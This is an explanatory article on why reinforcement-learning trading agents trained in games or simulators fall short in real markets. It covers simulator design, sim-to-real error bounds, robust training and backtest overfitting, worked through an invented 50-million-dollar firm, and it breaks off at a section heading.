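# How decision agents trained in closed games fail when moved into open markets

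## What a game holds fixed and a market does not

A decision agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and registers the result. Many of the best-known agents learned in games. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professional players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Researchers now use related methods to train agents that trade shares. These agents usually learn in a simulator, a program that stands in for the market during training or testing. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (Abbade and Costa, 2026) describes a persistent gap between simulated and live performance, which engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Much of this gap comes from conditions that are fixed in a game but change in a market.

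### How an agent learns a game

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward rather than by being shown the correct move. The agent acts, its environment returns a new state and a reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) explains the vocabulary with board games. The state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the reward comes at the end of the game, commonly +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The policy is the rule, usually learned, that the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A frozen policy is one that stops learning once training ends.

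Because the reward comes so late, the agent has to work out which earlier moves earned it. One common method is to estimate each position's value, which is the reward the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. After each move, the agent shifts its estimate for the previous position part of the way towards its estimate for the new one. If the two estimates are 0.2 and 0.6, and the agent corrects a tenth of the difference each time, the first rises to 0.24. Over very many games, the final results come to affect the estimates for the opening positions. Go has far too many positions to list in a table, so a neural network estimates their values, including those of positions that never came up in training.

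The agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it plays against copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, started with random moves and was given only the rules. Within 24 hours, it played chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any human, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The rules were enough because they determine exactly what follows from every move. A computer can therefore generate as much correct practice as the agent needs, which is not possible for share prices because nobody has a comparable set of rules for them.

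### What a trading agent does

A trading agent acts by placing orders, which are instructions to buy or sell. A limit order sets a price and waits for a match, while a market order trades immediately at the best available price. The exchange keeps the waiting orders in an order book, which *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) describes as two queues, one for buyers and one for sellers, each sorted by price and then by arrival time. The spread is the difference between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price in the book.

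Suppose one seller offers 300 shares at $100.02 each and another offers 500 at $100.04. If an agent places a market order for 600 shares, it buys 300 at each price, paying $100.03 on average, and the lowest remaining offer rises to $100.04. This rise is market impact, the price movement caused by the agent's own orders. Some of it fades when new sellers arrive, but some can last because other traders may take the purchase as a sign that the agent knew something they didn't.

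Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, which measures how widely they scatter around their average, and is normally stated per year. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (what safe government debt pays) divided by volatility, here always per year. Leverage is the size of the positions held divided by the trader's own capital. A trader with 10 million dollars who borrows enough to hold 50 million has leverage of 5, and a 20% fall in those positions wipes out the capital. Leverage multiplies average gains and volatility equally, so apart from borrowing costs it does not change the Sharpe ratio, and a high ratio is not evidence that positions are small enough for the trader to survive losses.

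### The parts of a game, one by one

A closed game is a training environment whose players, rules, possible moves and payoffs are fixed and fully specified. An open market is a real market, where participants, rules, available instruments and payoffs can change while the agent acts. Game theorists define a game by listing its parts, including the transition rule, P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

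| Part | Chess, Go or poker | A share market |
|---|---|---|
| Players | A known number, all present from the start | Traders enter, leave, copy each other and change their methods |
| States | The rules define every possible position | No complete list exists; other traders' holdings and plans stay hidden |
| Actions | The legal moves | Orders, whose permitted forms change; an exchange may halt trading |
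| Transition rule | Certain in chess and Go; in poker, the deck fixes the odds of each card | The orders of all traders set the next price, and their habits drift |
| Payoffs | A score that the players know in advance | Money, after fees, borrowing costs and market impact |
| Horizon | The game ends and the next begins afresh | No final whistle; losses carry over, and a trader can run out of capital |

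Hidden information and chance occur in games as well as markets. Zhang and colleagues contrast Go, where both players see everything, with Texas Hold'em poker, where nobody sees the opponent's cards. But a poker player knows that the deck has 52 cards and can work out the odds of the next one, whereas a trader has no known, fixed set of outcomes to calculate from. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025), a review of the field, traces a central difficulty to the transition rule, which standard algorithms assume stays constant even though markets change with behaviour, regulation, technology and the wider economy.

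Even a market's written rules change, as several events in 2026 show. The Nasdaq exchange, the New York Stock Exchange's Arca platform and others scheduled overnight trading to start on the evening of 6 December, extending their trading day to 23 hours. Overnight trades made up only 0.8% of volume in the April–June quarter, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), and analysts warn of more volatile prices at night. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, decided to allow price steps of half a cent in certain shares and to lower the cap on the fees that exchanges charge for trading against their quotes. In June 2026 the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) delayed both changes again, to November 2027. On the same day the SEC proposed to scrap the rule that stock trades must execute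 at the best available price, as Gillison (2026) reported in *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap 'order protection rule'*. These changes are unlikely to make an agent that holds shares for days fail, but somebody has to measure trading costs again after each one.

The difference in horizon gets too little attention. A Go program starts every game on an empty board, even after a loss, while a trading agent carries its losses forward. If it loses half its capital, it needs a 100% gain on the remainder to recover.

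Nobody can write down the full rule for how a market changes from one state to the next, so an agent has to train on a simpler model. This would remain a problem even if a market could be described mathematically as a very large game, with every trader, law and piece of news included in its state, as may be the case. Theory can prove useful results about some games. In some two-player games, for instance, equilibrium play guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. But any result proved for the model holds for the real market only as far as the two agree.

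### Three ways of failing

An agent might learn that when a large company's shares drop sharply on a Monday, they tend to recover by Thursday. It would then buy on Monday and sell on Thursday. This strategy can fail in three ways.

The first is regime change, a lasting shift in the statistical behaviour of a market that the agent did not cause. For example, interest rates rise, investors become more nervous, and Monday's losers now keep falling. In the notation above, the same state and action still lead to the same possible next states, but with different probabilities.

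Reflexivity is the feedback by which acting on a model of a market changes that market. Here, buying by the agent and by other firms that have found the same pattern pushes the price up on Monday afternoon, leaving little recovery to profit from by Thursday. The transition rule now depends on the agent's policy and on how many traders follow a similar one. The investor George Soros made the term well known in finance. His *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (2014) applies it only to situations with thinking participants, whose imperfect views influence events through their actions. That restriction seems unnecessary for trading agents, since an order moves the price whether or not any thought went into it.

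Reflexivity can stay invisible until enough traders act alike. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed violently on its opening day in June 2000. Each small movement made the pedestrians adjust their balance at the same moment, which pushed the bridge further. Engineers later found that the sway grew only slightly with up to 156 walkers, but sharply when ten more joined. The market equivalent is crowding, in which many traders hold similar positions and one trader's forced selling hurts the others. Testing one agent on its own does not reproduce this effect.

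An unknown unknown is an event that the agent's model cannot represent and so gives no probability. If the exchange shuts for a week, an agent whose simulator had a closing price for every day has no state for "no price". By contrast, the model can represent a 30% fall in one day, though perhaps with far too low a probability. The economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not, partly overlaps with this one.

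The three problems need different remedies. Fresh data can help after a regime change, once enough of it exists. The agent can learn little about reflexivity from past prices, because it was not trading when they were recorded. More training of the same kind does not help with an event the model cannot represent, so the firm has to rely on spare capital and a way to stop trading.

A single event can combine all of them, as the 1998 crisis of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management did. The fund bought higher-yielding bonds and bet against closely related ones, expecting the price gap to close. Its profits attracted imitators, the gaps narrowed, and quiet markets encouraged everyone to borrow more. Danielsson and Shin identify 6 July 1998, when the bank Salomon Brothers disbanded its own desk for such trades, as a milestone in the reversal. For any other fund with the same positions, that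 was a change from outside. In the feedback that followed, traders sold, prices moved against everyone in the trade, lenders demanded more collateral, and the borrowers had to sell again. A model built from past prices, without data on rivals' holdings, could not represent this spiral. Danielsson and Shin consider a collapse nearly certain under such conditions, so someone who looks at who else is in the trade can fairly easily foresee an event that the model leaves out.

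### An agent with 50 million dollars

An invented trading firm wants to use a reinforcement-learning agent to manage 50 million dollars in large US shares. The agent buys some shares and sells others short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Its long and short positions total 50 million dollars, so its leverage is 1, and it holds each position for five trading days on average. Its policy is frozen, and in testing it has a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 at 10% volatility. Using the same portfolio for every check lets readers weigh a doubtful assumption by the loss it could cause, in dollars.

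For a 50 million dollar portfolio with 10% annual volatility, a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 means an average return of 20% a year above the risk-free rate, or 10 million dollars. That is about 40,000 dollars per trading day over a 252-day year, while a typical daily swing is about 315,000 dollars. If the true ratio is 2.0 and yearly returns follow a bell curve, the agent falls short of the risk-free rate in about one year in 44. If the true ratio is 0.5, it falls short in roughly three years out of ten.

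The figure of 2.0 comes from a backtest, a test of a trading strategy on recorded past prices, and the agent learned in a simulator that also replays recorded prices. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) includes code for a minimal simulator of this kind. At each step, the program reads today's closing price and tomorrow's, carries out the agent's trade, deducts a cost and calculates the portfolio's new value. The reward is the logarithm of the new value divided by the old, so a rise from 50 to 50.5 million dollars earns about 0.00995. The agent's trades cannot change tomorrow's price, because it is already in the file. Danielsson and Shin distinguish roulette, where bets do not affect the wheel, from poker, where the outcome depends on the other players. Trading on replayed prices is like roulette in this respect, so an agent trained this way gets less practice against opponents who react than any chess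 program does.

The firm's training environment assumed the following:

- **The agent's orders never move a price.** *MTS* (2025), a paper on portfolio management, defends this on the ground that its trades are tiny next to the market. For one agent of this size in the largest shares that may be nearly true. It gets less true with every imitator.
- **Every order fills in full at a recorded closing price.**
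- **Each trade costs a flat 0.1% of its value.** Abbade and Costa call this a common simplification and object that the fee ignores trade size, volatility and the volume available.
- **The list of shares stays the same, and borrowing shares is free.** Both simplifications also appear in Abbade and Costa's own environments, which they built to be more realistic about costs.
- **The exchange opens on every scheduled day, under unchanged rules.**
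- **The price patterns of the training years continue.**

An error in the assumed trading cost can by itself halve the yearly gain. Replacing 50 million dollars of positions every five days means closing 50 million and opening another 50 million, which adds up to about 5 billion dollars of trades a year. At 0.1%, those trades cost about 5 million dollars, which the backtest has already deducted. If the true cost is 0.2%, they cost another 5 million, so the yearly gain drops from 10 million to 5 million and the Sharpe ratio falls to 1.0.

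The firm first checks how closely the simulator matches the real market, because the agent learned everything it knows in the simulator. It then examines the backtest, where luck or a model's memory of the past can look like skill. Next, it tests the agent under changed market conditions and against unfamiliar opponents, and measures how far the agent and its imitators would move prices. It also prepares for events that the model leaves out. People who did not build the agent then review all the evidence for model risk, the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. They provide effective challenge, which is critical review by competent, independent people with the standing to force changes. If the agent passes, it trades a small amount of real money under limits, and a named person can switch it off.

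## Building a market simulator and estimating how far it is from the market

The firm's replay simulator is cheap to build and uses prices that actually occurred, but it cannot respond to the agent. The firm could instead use a simulator that does respond, but most of these rely on artificial traders whose behavior somebody has to specify, so the simulated market may not resemble the real one.

### Replaying recorded orders

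A replay can be more detailed than the firm's if the program stores every order that reached the exchange instead of prices. It then resubmits those orders at their original times and lets the agent's orders join the same order book. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) did this in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, using an hour of recorded trading that contained 86,615 order events. In each of 100 fresh runs, their test agent bought twice the number of shares on offer at the best price. The price jumped because the purchase used up the cheapest offers, then drifted back towards its recorded path. It drifted back because the later orders in the recording arrived exactly as they had on the real day, when nobody had made the purchase.

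Balch and colleagues then ran a similar test with 100 simple artificial traders in place of the recording. These traders decide at random whether to buy or sell, and base their prices on a noisy estimate of the share's value. Each simulation ran twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without it, so any difference in price came from the order. This time the price settled at a new level, because the order had changed what the other traders owned and therefore the prices they would accept. Balch and colleagues think this lasting change fits existing models of market impact better, but they don't call the artificial market the better test because it is unclear how realistic its traders are.

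Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, distinguish direct impact, which comes from using up waiting orders, from indirect impact, which comes from other traders changing their behaviour. Recorded order books can reproduce only direct impact. New orders refill the book long before the firm's five-day holding period ends, so indirect impact is probably the bigger concern.

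Replay still has a large advantage for this firm. Its agent holds many shares at once, some long and some short, and recorded prices show how those shares moved together. The interactive experiments in this section each simulate a single share or fund, so running the firm's agent in any of them would take a lot of extra work.

### Filling a market with artificial traders

Balch and colleagues ran both tests in ABIDES, an open-source program that simulates an exchange. In a typical ABIDES market, one program matches orders and many others act as traders, each following rules that somebody wrote. Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023), in *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, used the following population to study price bubbles:

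- 50 value traders, who know roughly what the share is worth and buy when it is cheap
- 500 noise traders, who trade in random directions at random times
- 8 momentum traders, who follow recent price moves with limit orders
- 5 herding traders, who follow the same moves with market orders and so push the price much faster
- 1 market maker, who always offers both to buy and to sell

The researchers created markets without bubbles by removing the five herding traders. They trained some reinforcement-learning agents only in these calm markets and others only in markets with bubbles, then tested both groups in 1,000 bubble markets. The agents trained in calm markets made an average profit of 44.6% of their starting cash, compared with 98.8% for those trained with bubbles. An agent trained without bubbles learned to chase short-term price moves, while an agent trained with bubbles learned to trade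 against them.

That is a large effect from five traders out of 564. A rule-based simulator is useful because its builder can make such a change and see exactly what follows, but the builder also has to get the numbers right. Zhu and colleagues describe their mix of traders as similar to a real market's, but a firm has no register of traders to check this against. The value traders also rely on a "fundamental" price that the program supplies and no real exchange publishes.

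Artificial traders can also learn their behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning in Agent-Based Market Simulation* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a market from four market makers and ten other traders, all reinforcement-learning agents with different goals. It compares the resulting prices with one day of real trading in Google, Apple and Amazon shares in 2012. One of its measures is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when extreme returns are common.

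| Time between prices | Real shares | Agents that keep learning | Frozen agents | Traders with random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 92.26 | 10.24 | 142.65 | 3.15 |
| 30 seconds | 5.11 | 6.68 | 117.87 | 1.13 |
| 60 seconds | 3.51 | 5.29 | 98.11 | 1.23 |
| 120 seconds | 2.41 | 3.76 | 54.01 | 0.84 |

The agents that kept learning come closest to the real shares at 30 seconds and above, though the random traders are nearly as close at one and two minutes. No version is close at one second. A simulator can therefore pass a realism test at one time scale and fail it at another, so a match over seconds is weak evidence of realism for the firm, which trades over days.

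Yao and colleagues also added a seller who dumped shares for five seconds. The price recovered fully in the market of frozen agents but only partly where the agents kept learning, which agrees better with research on large sales in real markets. A firm that tests its sales in a simulator full of frozen traders could therefore underestimate what they would cost. However, the behaviour of learning agents is hard to calibrate to a particular market, and Yao and colleagues have not solved this problem for their own system.

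Another approach trains a model on recorded orders to generate plausible new orders from recent ones, somewhat as a language model continues a text. The agent's orders join the sequence and can influence what the model generates next. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Ma and Huang, 2025) cites two such systems, TRADES and MarS, among recent attempts at more realistic simulation. This approach doesn't require rules for each type of trader, but the model learns which orders tend to follow others, not what an order causes. Many large purchases in the records came just after good news, and the price would have risen without them. The model may therefore exaggerate the effect of a large purchase that has no news behind it.

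### Imitating traders who never existed

Zhang and Yu (2026), in *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, tried to create a varied set of artificial traders from price data alone. They took minute-by-minute prices from 2019 to 2024 for QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index of large companies, and split them by hand at major peaks and troughs. They labelled each minute in each segment "buy", "hold" or "sell" according to whether the price later rose or fell by a large amount, such as 10%. They then trained a separate neural network on each segment to reproduce its labels. This produced ten traders, some very active and one that never traded.

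Another network weighted the ten traders' actions to predict the next price change. Zhang and Yu trained it to follow real prices as closely as possible. Finally, they put a reinforcement-learning agent into this market, added its orders to those of the ten traders, and charged a fee of 0.5% per trade.

In tests on 12 stretches of recorded prices, the finished agent returned 1.98% on average, compared with 0.96% for holding the fund. Its maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, averaged 4.97%, compared with 9.11% for holding. The agent gained less than the fund in rising markets (12.24% versus 18.64%) and lost less in falling markets (6.63% versus 14.19%).

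Much of this seems to come from owning less of the fund. A trader who kept half the money in cash would have made about 9.3% in the rising markets and lost about 7.1% in the falling ones. The agent did somewhat better in both, so it may have learned something more, but 12 tests are weak evidence.

The paper's conclusion that the agent has the best risk-adjusted returns conflicts with its own results. A simpler agent, which Zhang and Yu trained only to imitate the labels, had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.00438, against 0.00077 for the main agent. These figures are presumably per minute, which would make the yearly ratios about 1.4 and 0.24. The simpler agent still lost 0.64% on average, which is possible despite its positive average Sharpe ratio because both numbers are averages over 12 tests. The two agents are hard to rank on this evidence.

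The simulator's ten traders copy labels made with hindsight, which no real trader had. The network that sets prices learned from a history without the agent, so it had no example of an extra order moving the price. Because the final tests replay recorded prices, they can't show whether the simulated market impact was realistic. Zhang and Yu plan to add an order book and then run several months of paper trading, which uses live prices and pretend money. These steps would help with some of these problems, but paper trading can't test market impact either, because pretend orders don't move prices.

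### How much a small error can matter

Suppose the firm has picked a simulator and knows roughly how wrong it is. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's value in the simulator can be from its value in the real environment. The difference is at most

e_R / (1 − γ) + γ · e_P · R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here γ is the discount factor, R_max is the largest possible reward per step and e_R is the largest error in the simulator's rewards. The transition error, e_P, is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulator's probabilities for each next state and the real ones, taken at the starting state where that sum is largest. If the simulator gives a share a 50% chance each of rising and falling tomorrow, while the true chances are 49.5% and 50.5%, then e_P is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01.

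With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, no error in the rewards and e_P = 0.01, the bound is 49.5. The most any policy could earn is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. So an error of half a percentage point in each day's probabilities could, at worst, put the simulator's estimate of a policy's earnings off by about half that maximum.

Half of e_P, or 0.005, is the share of probability assigned to the wrong next state. In the worst case, the right state has a value of 100 and the wrong one has a value of 0, so one step's mistake reduces the value by 0.99 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.495. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss that recurs at every step adds up to 100 times its size, or 49.5.

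This sum counts some losses twice, because a path that has already gone wrong cannot go wrong again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) corrects for this and gives the smallest bound that always holds, which is about 33.1 for the same numbers. The paper also shows that an agent that learns the best policy for the simulator and then uses it in the real environment can lose up to twice this bound, or about 66 out of 100, compared with the best policy for that environment.

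The result depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.9, the original formula gives 0.45 out of a possible 10, or 4.5% instead of 49.5%.

All of this is a worst case, and the firm would ordinarily lose much less from such an error. If its portfolio gains or loses 315,000 dollars every day, it needs to gain on about 56.3% of days to earn the expected 40,000 dollars a day on average. If the true share of winning days is half a percentage point lower, the firm earns about 3,150 dollars a day less than expected, or 0.8 million dollars a year. That 8% shortfall is painful, but the firm would survive it.

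The worst case looks more like ruin. Lobel and Parr prove their bound with an example in which one state gives a reward of 1 forever and the other gives nothing forever. A market version would be a simulator that misses a 0.5% daily chance of a loss big enough to close the firm. Over 100 trading days, the chance of closure is 39%. The firm's leverage of 1 makes such a loss unlikely, but the worst case is more realistic for a trader with leverage of 20.

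The firm can't realistically collect enough data to check whether its e_P is as low as 0.01. Even for a single share that can only rise or fall, it would need about 10,000 days of data to estimate the chance of a rise with a standard error of half a percentage point. That is about 40 years of trading, and the chance would have to stay the same throughout. A real simulator has many more states and needs accurate probabilities in each of them. So the lemma is useful for understanding how errors grow, but the firm can't use it to certify a simulator.

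A low average error is not enough either. Jiang (2018) proved in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* that a simulator can be useless even if it is wrong about only one action in one state. In his example, the simulator shows the only gate in a maze as a wall, so the agent must try the obstacles one by one, as if it had no simulator. Similarly, the firm's simulator might model every normal day correctly but be wrong about whether anyone will buy the firm's shares in a panic.

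Training makes this worse because it pushes the agent toward whatever earns the most reward, even if that reward exists only because of a simulator error. Balch and colleagues warn that an agent trained on replayed data may exploit conditions that would disappear in a market that responds to its trades. The firm should therefore compare predicted and real trading costs in the situations where its agent trades most, and give less weight to averages over all days.

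### What robot builders do

Engineers who train robots in simulation have the same problem and can test their solutions on real machines. They can use system identification, measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator to match. They can also use domain randomization, training the policy in many simulators with randomly varied friction, weights, delays or lighting so that it learns to cope with all of them. A third option is to fine-tune the policy by continuing its training on a smaller amount of real data.

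OpenAI's work with a robot hand made domain randomization well known. In 2018 the company trained a policy in simulation to turn objects in a humanlike hand with 24 degrees of freedom, varying both the physics and the appearance of the scene. In 2019 it widened the range of variation as the policy improved, and the real hand then manipulated a Rubik's Cube.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reviews this work and what followed it. In some cases, randomization alone was not enough. For one four-legged robot, engineers first had to build a better model of its motors and then randomize only what they still didn't know. Drones trained largely in simulation have beaten human champions at racing, and their engineers also used data from real flights to correct the simulator.

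Fine-tuning can save a lot of real practice. In one project that He and Xu describe, a robot arm trained only in simulation succeeded in 70% of real grasps. After 5,000 real practice grasps it succeeded in 91%, about as well as a system that had trained on 580,000. But a gap often remains. In another project, policies trained in a simulator with very realistic images succeeded 86.25% of the time, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on the real robot. He and Xu also graded the evidence in 185 papers and found no independent replication of any of the main claims, so even in robotics these numbers should be treated with some caution.

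Papers disagree somewhat about whether to measure the real system or randomize the simulator. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) presents randomization as a way to avoid painstaking calibration. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested the choice on a simulated pendulum, with a second simulator standing in for reality. The training simulator started with the wrong mass and length. The policy scored −771 without measurements and −344 after ten measurement runs, where scores closer to zero are better. Randomizing over the whole plausible range, which included the true values, improved the score only to −749.

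This is probably because a policy that has to handle every possible pendulum is mediocre on each one. Once Rizvi and Tomar had any measurements, even randomizing over a narrow range made the result worse.

Their test favored measurement, however, because only two numbers were unknown and the simulator had the right equations. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to help more when the simulator's structure is wrong, as it normally is in a market.

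### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Markets are reflexive, so a measurement of how other traders behave can go out of date because the agent acted on it. For instance, the other traders might start to trade ahead of its orders. A robot hand learning to turn a cube doesn't have this problem, because the physics doesn't change in response to what the hand learns.

Real trials are also hard to repeat in a market. An engineer can put the cube back in the hand and start again. Balch and colleagues could run their artificial market with and without the large order, but they point out that in a real market nobody can know what would have happened without the order. The firm can partly make up for this by choosing at random which of its planned orders to place and comparing average prices afterwards. This gives only an average effect, limited to recent conditions and the order sizes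 it tried.

The firm also has little data. With a holding period of five days, it gets about 50 separate periods a year, so it would need a century to collect 5,000, the number of practice grasps that the robot arm used for fine-tuning. The agent learns more from each period than this comparison suggests because it holds many shares at a time, but shares tend to move together, which limits the extra information.

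Some parts of a market behave a bit like physics. An exchange matches orders by published rules, and the firm can take thousands of measurements of fees, spreads and the fraction of orders that fill. The lesson from the pendulum, to measure first, seems right for these parts. The firm can't measure how other traders will respond next year, so it has to train and test the agent over a range of possible responses. A sensible simulator would probably keep the replayed prices, because they preserve the links between shares, and replace the flat 0.1% fee with measured costs and a range around them. The firm could separately use an artificial market, one share at a time, to see whether the agent behaves strangely when other traders respond.

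### Training against a set of possible markets

Domain randomization usually aims for a good average result over many simulators, while robust reinforcement learning aims for a good result in the worst case. The designer defines a set of possible markets, called the uncertainty set, and the agent looks for the policy whose worst result across that set is best.

Suppose an action leads to one of three states, worth 0, 50 and 100, with equal probability. Its average value is 50. If the uncertainty set allows 0.05 of the probability to move, then in the worst market it moves from the best state to the worst, and the value falls to 45. The algorithm trains with 45 instead of 50, and repeats this calculation for every state and action it encounters.

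In many methods the uncertainty set is symmetric, meaning it allows shifts of the same size in every direction. Ma and Huang argue that this is a poor fit for market impact, because buying tends to push the price up and selling tends to push it down. With a symmetric set, an agent that has just bought shares must also guard against its own purchase lowering the price. Guarding against this unlikely outcome may lead it to give up good trades.

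Ma and Huang replace the symmetric set with an elliptic one, which contains all points whose distances to two fixed points add up to no more than a given amount. By choosing the fixed points, the designer can tilt the set towards price rises after purchases and price falls after sales. They also derive formulas for the worst market in several such sets, so the algorithm doesn't need a slow search at each step.

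They trained agents on a year of prices without any market impact and tested them on the six months from June to December 2022, with impact simulated from real order data. These are the resulting Sharpe ratios for Meta, Microsoft and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index:

| Method | Meta | Microsoft | SPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule, no learning | −0.95 | 1.10 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.74 | −1.75 | −1.64 |
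| Robust, symmetric set | −0.28 | −0.82 | 0.17 |
| Robust, elliptic set | 2.48 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

The elliptic method beat both of the other learning methods on all three assets. The paper says the method consistently has the highest Sharpe ratio, but the simple momentum rule did slightly better on SPY. These yearly Sharpe ratios are also estimated from only six months of returns, which gives them a standard error of about 1.4, so most of the differences between neighbouring numbers in this table could be luck.

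Ma and Huang also tested portfolios of several assets, increasing the trading volume to around 200 million. When they included market impact, the ordinary agent's results got much worse, while the elliptic agent's changed little. This is encouraging for a firm that hopes to grow, although the impact was again simulated.

Caution can reduce returns: on Meta, the ordinary agent earned an annualized 44.8%, while the agent with the symmetric set lost 5.7%. But on Microsoft and SPY, the ordinary agent lost money and the agent with the symmetric set did better. He and Xu conclude from robotics that worst-case training helps when conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, and otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily. The firm seems to be in a situation where such training helps, but it still has to decide how large a set to use.

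Training against a large set can quickly make the agent too cautious, as the trading costs show. Before costs, the firm's backtest gains about 15 million dollars a year, or roughly 0.6% on each five-day position. If opening and closing a position each cost 0.1%, the round trip costs 0.2%. But if the firm trains its agent against any cost up to 0.3% each way, the agent has to assume 0.6% for the round trip, so the average trade only breaks even. The agent might then skip about half of its trades. If the true cost is 0.1% each way, the firm loses the profit on every skipped trade that would have gained between 0.2% and 0.6% before costs. Good cost measurements would let the firm use a narrower range and keep many of those trades.

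Even a very wide range would not cover unknown unknowns, because Ma and Huang's method only moves probability between states that the simulator already contains.

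## Testing on past prices without mistaking luck or memory for skill

Even a simulator with accurate costs would not make the firm's backtest trustworthy. The firm trained its agent under 1,000 settings, each a combination of reward, inputs and learning speed. It tested every version on the same five years of later prices and kept the best one, which had a Sharpe ratio of 2.0. Some of that figure is probably luck. If the firm adds a language model to read the news, some of the result may also be memory, because the model's training data may cover those five years.

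### How precisely five years can measure a Sharpe ratio

Suppose an agent's yearly returns above the risk-free rate have mean m and standard deviation v, so its true Sharpe ratio is m/v. Over T independent years, the measured mean has a standard error of v/√T. Dividing by v gives the standard error of the Sharpe ratio, about 1/√T. For five years this is about 0.45, so a measured ratio of 2.0 is compatible with a true ratio from about 1.1 to 2.9.

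Using daily prices doesn't reduce this error. Five years contain 1,260 daily returns, so the daily Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1/√1,260. Multiplying by √252 to convert it to a yearly figure gives 1/√5 again. More frequent prices help measure volatility, but the estimated average return depends almost entirely on the first and last prices in the record.

An agent with a true annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.0 needs about one year of data for its measured ratio to be two standard errors above zero. An agent with a true ratio of 1.0 needs four years, and one with a true ratio of 0.5 needs 16.

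In several common cases, 1/√T understates the standard error. If each day's return has a correlation of 0.1 with the previous day's, the real standard error is about 11% larger. Occasional large losses also increase it. If d is the daily Sharpe ratio, the squared standard error is multiplied by 1 − ad + (k − 1)d²/4, where a is the skewness (negative when the extreme moves are mostly losses) and k is the kurtosis (3 for a bell curve). For the firm's d of 0.126, a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10 give a factor of 1.16, which makes the standard error 8% larger.

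Those corrections are small compared with the effect of a loss missing from the record. A strategy with a 5% chance of crashing each year has a 77% chance of avoiding a crash for five years. If it does, its backtest shows steady gains, and no formula can recover the missing loss from them. The calculation also assumes that the true ratio stays constant, which would be false if the market underwent a lasting change.

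### The best of 1,000 worthless agents

Now suppose that all 1,000 versions are worthless, with true Sharpe ratios of zero. Their measured ratios still scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.45, and the firm keeps the highest. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado, who study errors in backtesting, approximate the expected highest of N independent results as

s × [(1 − c) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + c · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

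Here s is the standard deviation of the measured ratios, c is about 0.577 (Euler's constant) and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of outcomes fall. For N = 1,000, the two points are 3.09 and 3.38, and the bracket comes to about 3.25. Multiplying that by s, which is 0.447 here, gives a Sharpe ratio of about 1.45 from luck alone.

The table gives exact expected values, which the formula matches closely:

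| Worthless versions tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 1.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.17 | 1.54 |

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), which Bailey and López de Prado wrote with two colleagues, proves that a fairly small number of trials can produce a high Sharpe ratio in a backtest. It also criticizes analysts for rarely reporting how many trials they ran. Without that number, readers can't judge a Sharpe ratio of 2.0, which would be impressive from a single trial but could easily arise by chance in a million.

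The firm's 2.0 is well above 1.45. If the 1,000 versions were independent and worthless, the best would reach 2.0 only about 0.4% of the time, so pure luck is a poor explanation. But that doesn't mean the true ratio is 2.0.

Suppose instead that some versions are better than others, and that their true ratios scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4. Measurement error raises the standard deviation of the measured ratios to √(0.16 + 0.20) = 0.6. The best of 1,000 versions should then measure about 1.95, almost exactly what the firm saw. Real differences account for 0.16 of the total variance of 0.36, or 44%. A version that measures 2.0 therefore has an expected true ratio of about 0.9, which would earn the firm 4.4 million dollars a year instead of 10 million.

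The 0.4 is an assumption, but the firm can roughly check it against the spread of its 1,000 results, which is a good reason to keep the results of rejected versions.

### Separating skill from luck

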